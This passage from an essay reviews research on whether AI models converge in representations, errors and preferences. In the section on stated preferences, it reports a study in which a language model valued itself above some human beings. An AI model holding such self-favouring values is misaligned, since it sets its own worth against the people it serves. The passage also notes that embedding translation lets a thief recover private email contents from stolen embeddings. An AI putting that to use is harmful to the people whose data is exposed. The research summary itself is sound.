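To test the translator, Jha and colleagues checked whether a passage's translated embedding was closer to its true counterpart than to any of about 8,000 others. For models built on different base networks, this was true 82–100% of the time, while it was essentially never true of untranslated embeddings. Three of the models shared a base network, BERT, and their embeddings matched at least 99% of the time without translation, evidently because they had kept much of what they inherited from BERT.

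This is the best evidence so far that separately developed models share fine structure, but it applies to models that read text and have similar objectives. The translators were trained on Wikipedia passages, and on medical records their success between different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. Translating into the space of CLIP, which learned partly from images, succeeded at most 35% of the time. The method also needs a lot of data. In one case, cutting one model's share from a million embeddings to 50,000 reduced success from 92% to 81%, and cutting the share to 10,000 reduced success to 1%.

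### Equal outputs, different internals

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so one image shows its entire behaviour. Each neuron's activity also forms an image, so we can see how the network builds the final picture.

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which networks evolved through a search with no fixed target. They trained the other with gradient descent to reproduce the image. The outputs matched, but the internals were very different. The evolved network had roughly one component for each feature of the picture. The trained network split single features among unrelated neurons, and changing one feature disturbed others.

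Small changes to the evolved network's weights tended to produce sensible variations on the skull, but this was much less true of the trained network. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have disorganised internals like the trained network's, but they have shown this only for small networks that draw pictures.

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes a milder case in small networks that read handwritten digits. Networks with different training histories reached the same accuracy, yet their representations still differed after 50,000 updates of common training. The differences might disappear with longer training, and equal accuracy doesn't mean the networks made the same mistakes.

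### Shared mistakes

Shared mistakes among language models are informative because something other than the truth led the models to the same wrong answer. Several models may agree on a correct answer only because it is true.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one collection of test results and 71 on another. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, but many pairs agreed much more often. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly known direct connection. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, as did models with shared characteristics.

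*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went against it.

Shared text, shared training methods or the questions themselves could explain these results. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but people who get this wrong mostly say 10 cents. The puzzle leads many people into the same shortcut even if they learned from different sources, and some test questions may do the same to models. Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are approaching an ideal, because they can also converge on errors.

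### Stated preferences

Preferences are closer to what distinguishes one ideal agent from another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models for many preferences and checked whether these were consistent enough for a utility function to describe them. They found that the preferences were highly coherent, and more so in larger models. Some were unwelcome, such as a model valuing itself above some human beings.

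Coherent models need not converge. A model that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water is coherent if it also prefers tea to water, and a model with the opposite order is just as coherent. Larger models could therefore all come closer to having a utility function without their preferences becoming more alike.

Stated preferences can also be unstable. In prisoner's dilemma tests by Kundu and colleagues, some models changed their choices in response to a similarity score that came from coin tosses. A model's answers about its values may likewise depend on irrelevant features of the question, and they may not match what it does.

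### World, data or methods?

Models might be alike because they learned about the same world, were trained on the same documents, or were built with the same methods. Only the first cause supports the idea that the world determines what models converge to. Most studies compare models that share all three, but some designs can partly separate their effects.

| Comparison | What it can isolate | What remains mixed |
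|---|---|---|
| Trained and untrained networks of the same design | Similarity that comes from the design alone | World and data |
| Same design, different data sets | The effect of the choice of data set | World and data, if the sets overlap |
| Same data, different designs or tasks | The effect of methods | World and data |
| Image models and language models | Whether similarity requires the same files | The world and people's choices about what to record |

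*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) used the second and third designs to measure how far the features of one vision model recur in others. Seven versions of CLIP with the same architecture but different training sets gave similar results, and neither architecture nor data set nor training task alone explained why some features recur so widely. This favours the explanation that models converge because they learn about a common world. But all seven training sets consist of captioned pictures from the web, so they have much more in common than seven random samples of the world would.

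*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence against convergence. Among the language models it compared, architecture family predicted similarity better than training organisation or data source did. Words on related topics formed clusters in three of four models, but well-disguised synonyms did so in only one, as one would expect if the models had learned which words tend to appear together rather than a deeper level of meaning. The paper leaves the question open, partly because models with similar architectures often have similar data too.

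Comparing vision models with language models avoids shared training files, and it has produced some evidence of convergence. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that when people preferred one picture for a caption over another, the vision model's representation of the preferred picture was also closer to the language model's representation of the caption. But people choose what to photograph, what to write about and how to caption the pictures, so the two models may have converged on human interests as much as on the world. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* concedes that completely independent data is unattainable for today's largest models.

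### From representations to choices

Suppose a network scores every available action and takes the highest-scoring one. Reversing the sign of the final layer's weights in a copy of the network leaves all the earlier layers unchanged, so the two networks match perfectly on every measure of similarity between those layers. But the copy ranks the actions in the opposite order and takes the one that the original scores lowest.

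Jha and colleagues' translator shows how a company and a thief can use the same knowledge for opposite goals. It lets someone who steals a database of embeddings recover information about the original documents. For some pairs of models, it did so for as many as 80% of a sample of company emails.

Similarity scores also cover only the inputs in the test set, so they can't reveal disagreements about actions that nobody has tried.

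Researchers could determine what causes networks to converge by training networks of different designs on separate data from simulated worlds whose rules they control. If networks trained on the same world matched in their finest detail, and matched more closely than networks of the same design trained on different worlds, the world would be the main cause. Evidence that capable agents approach a single limit would also require those networks to make the same choices in situations that none of their training had covered.
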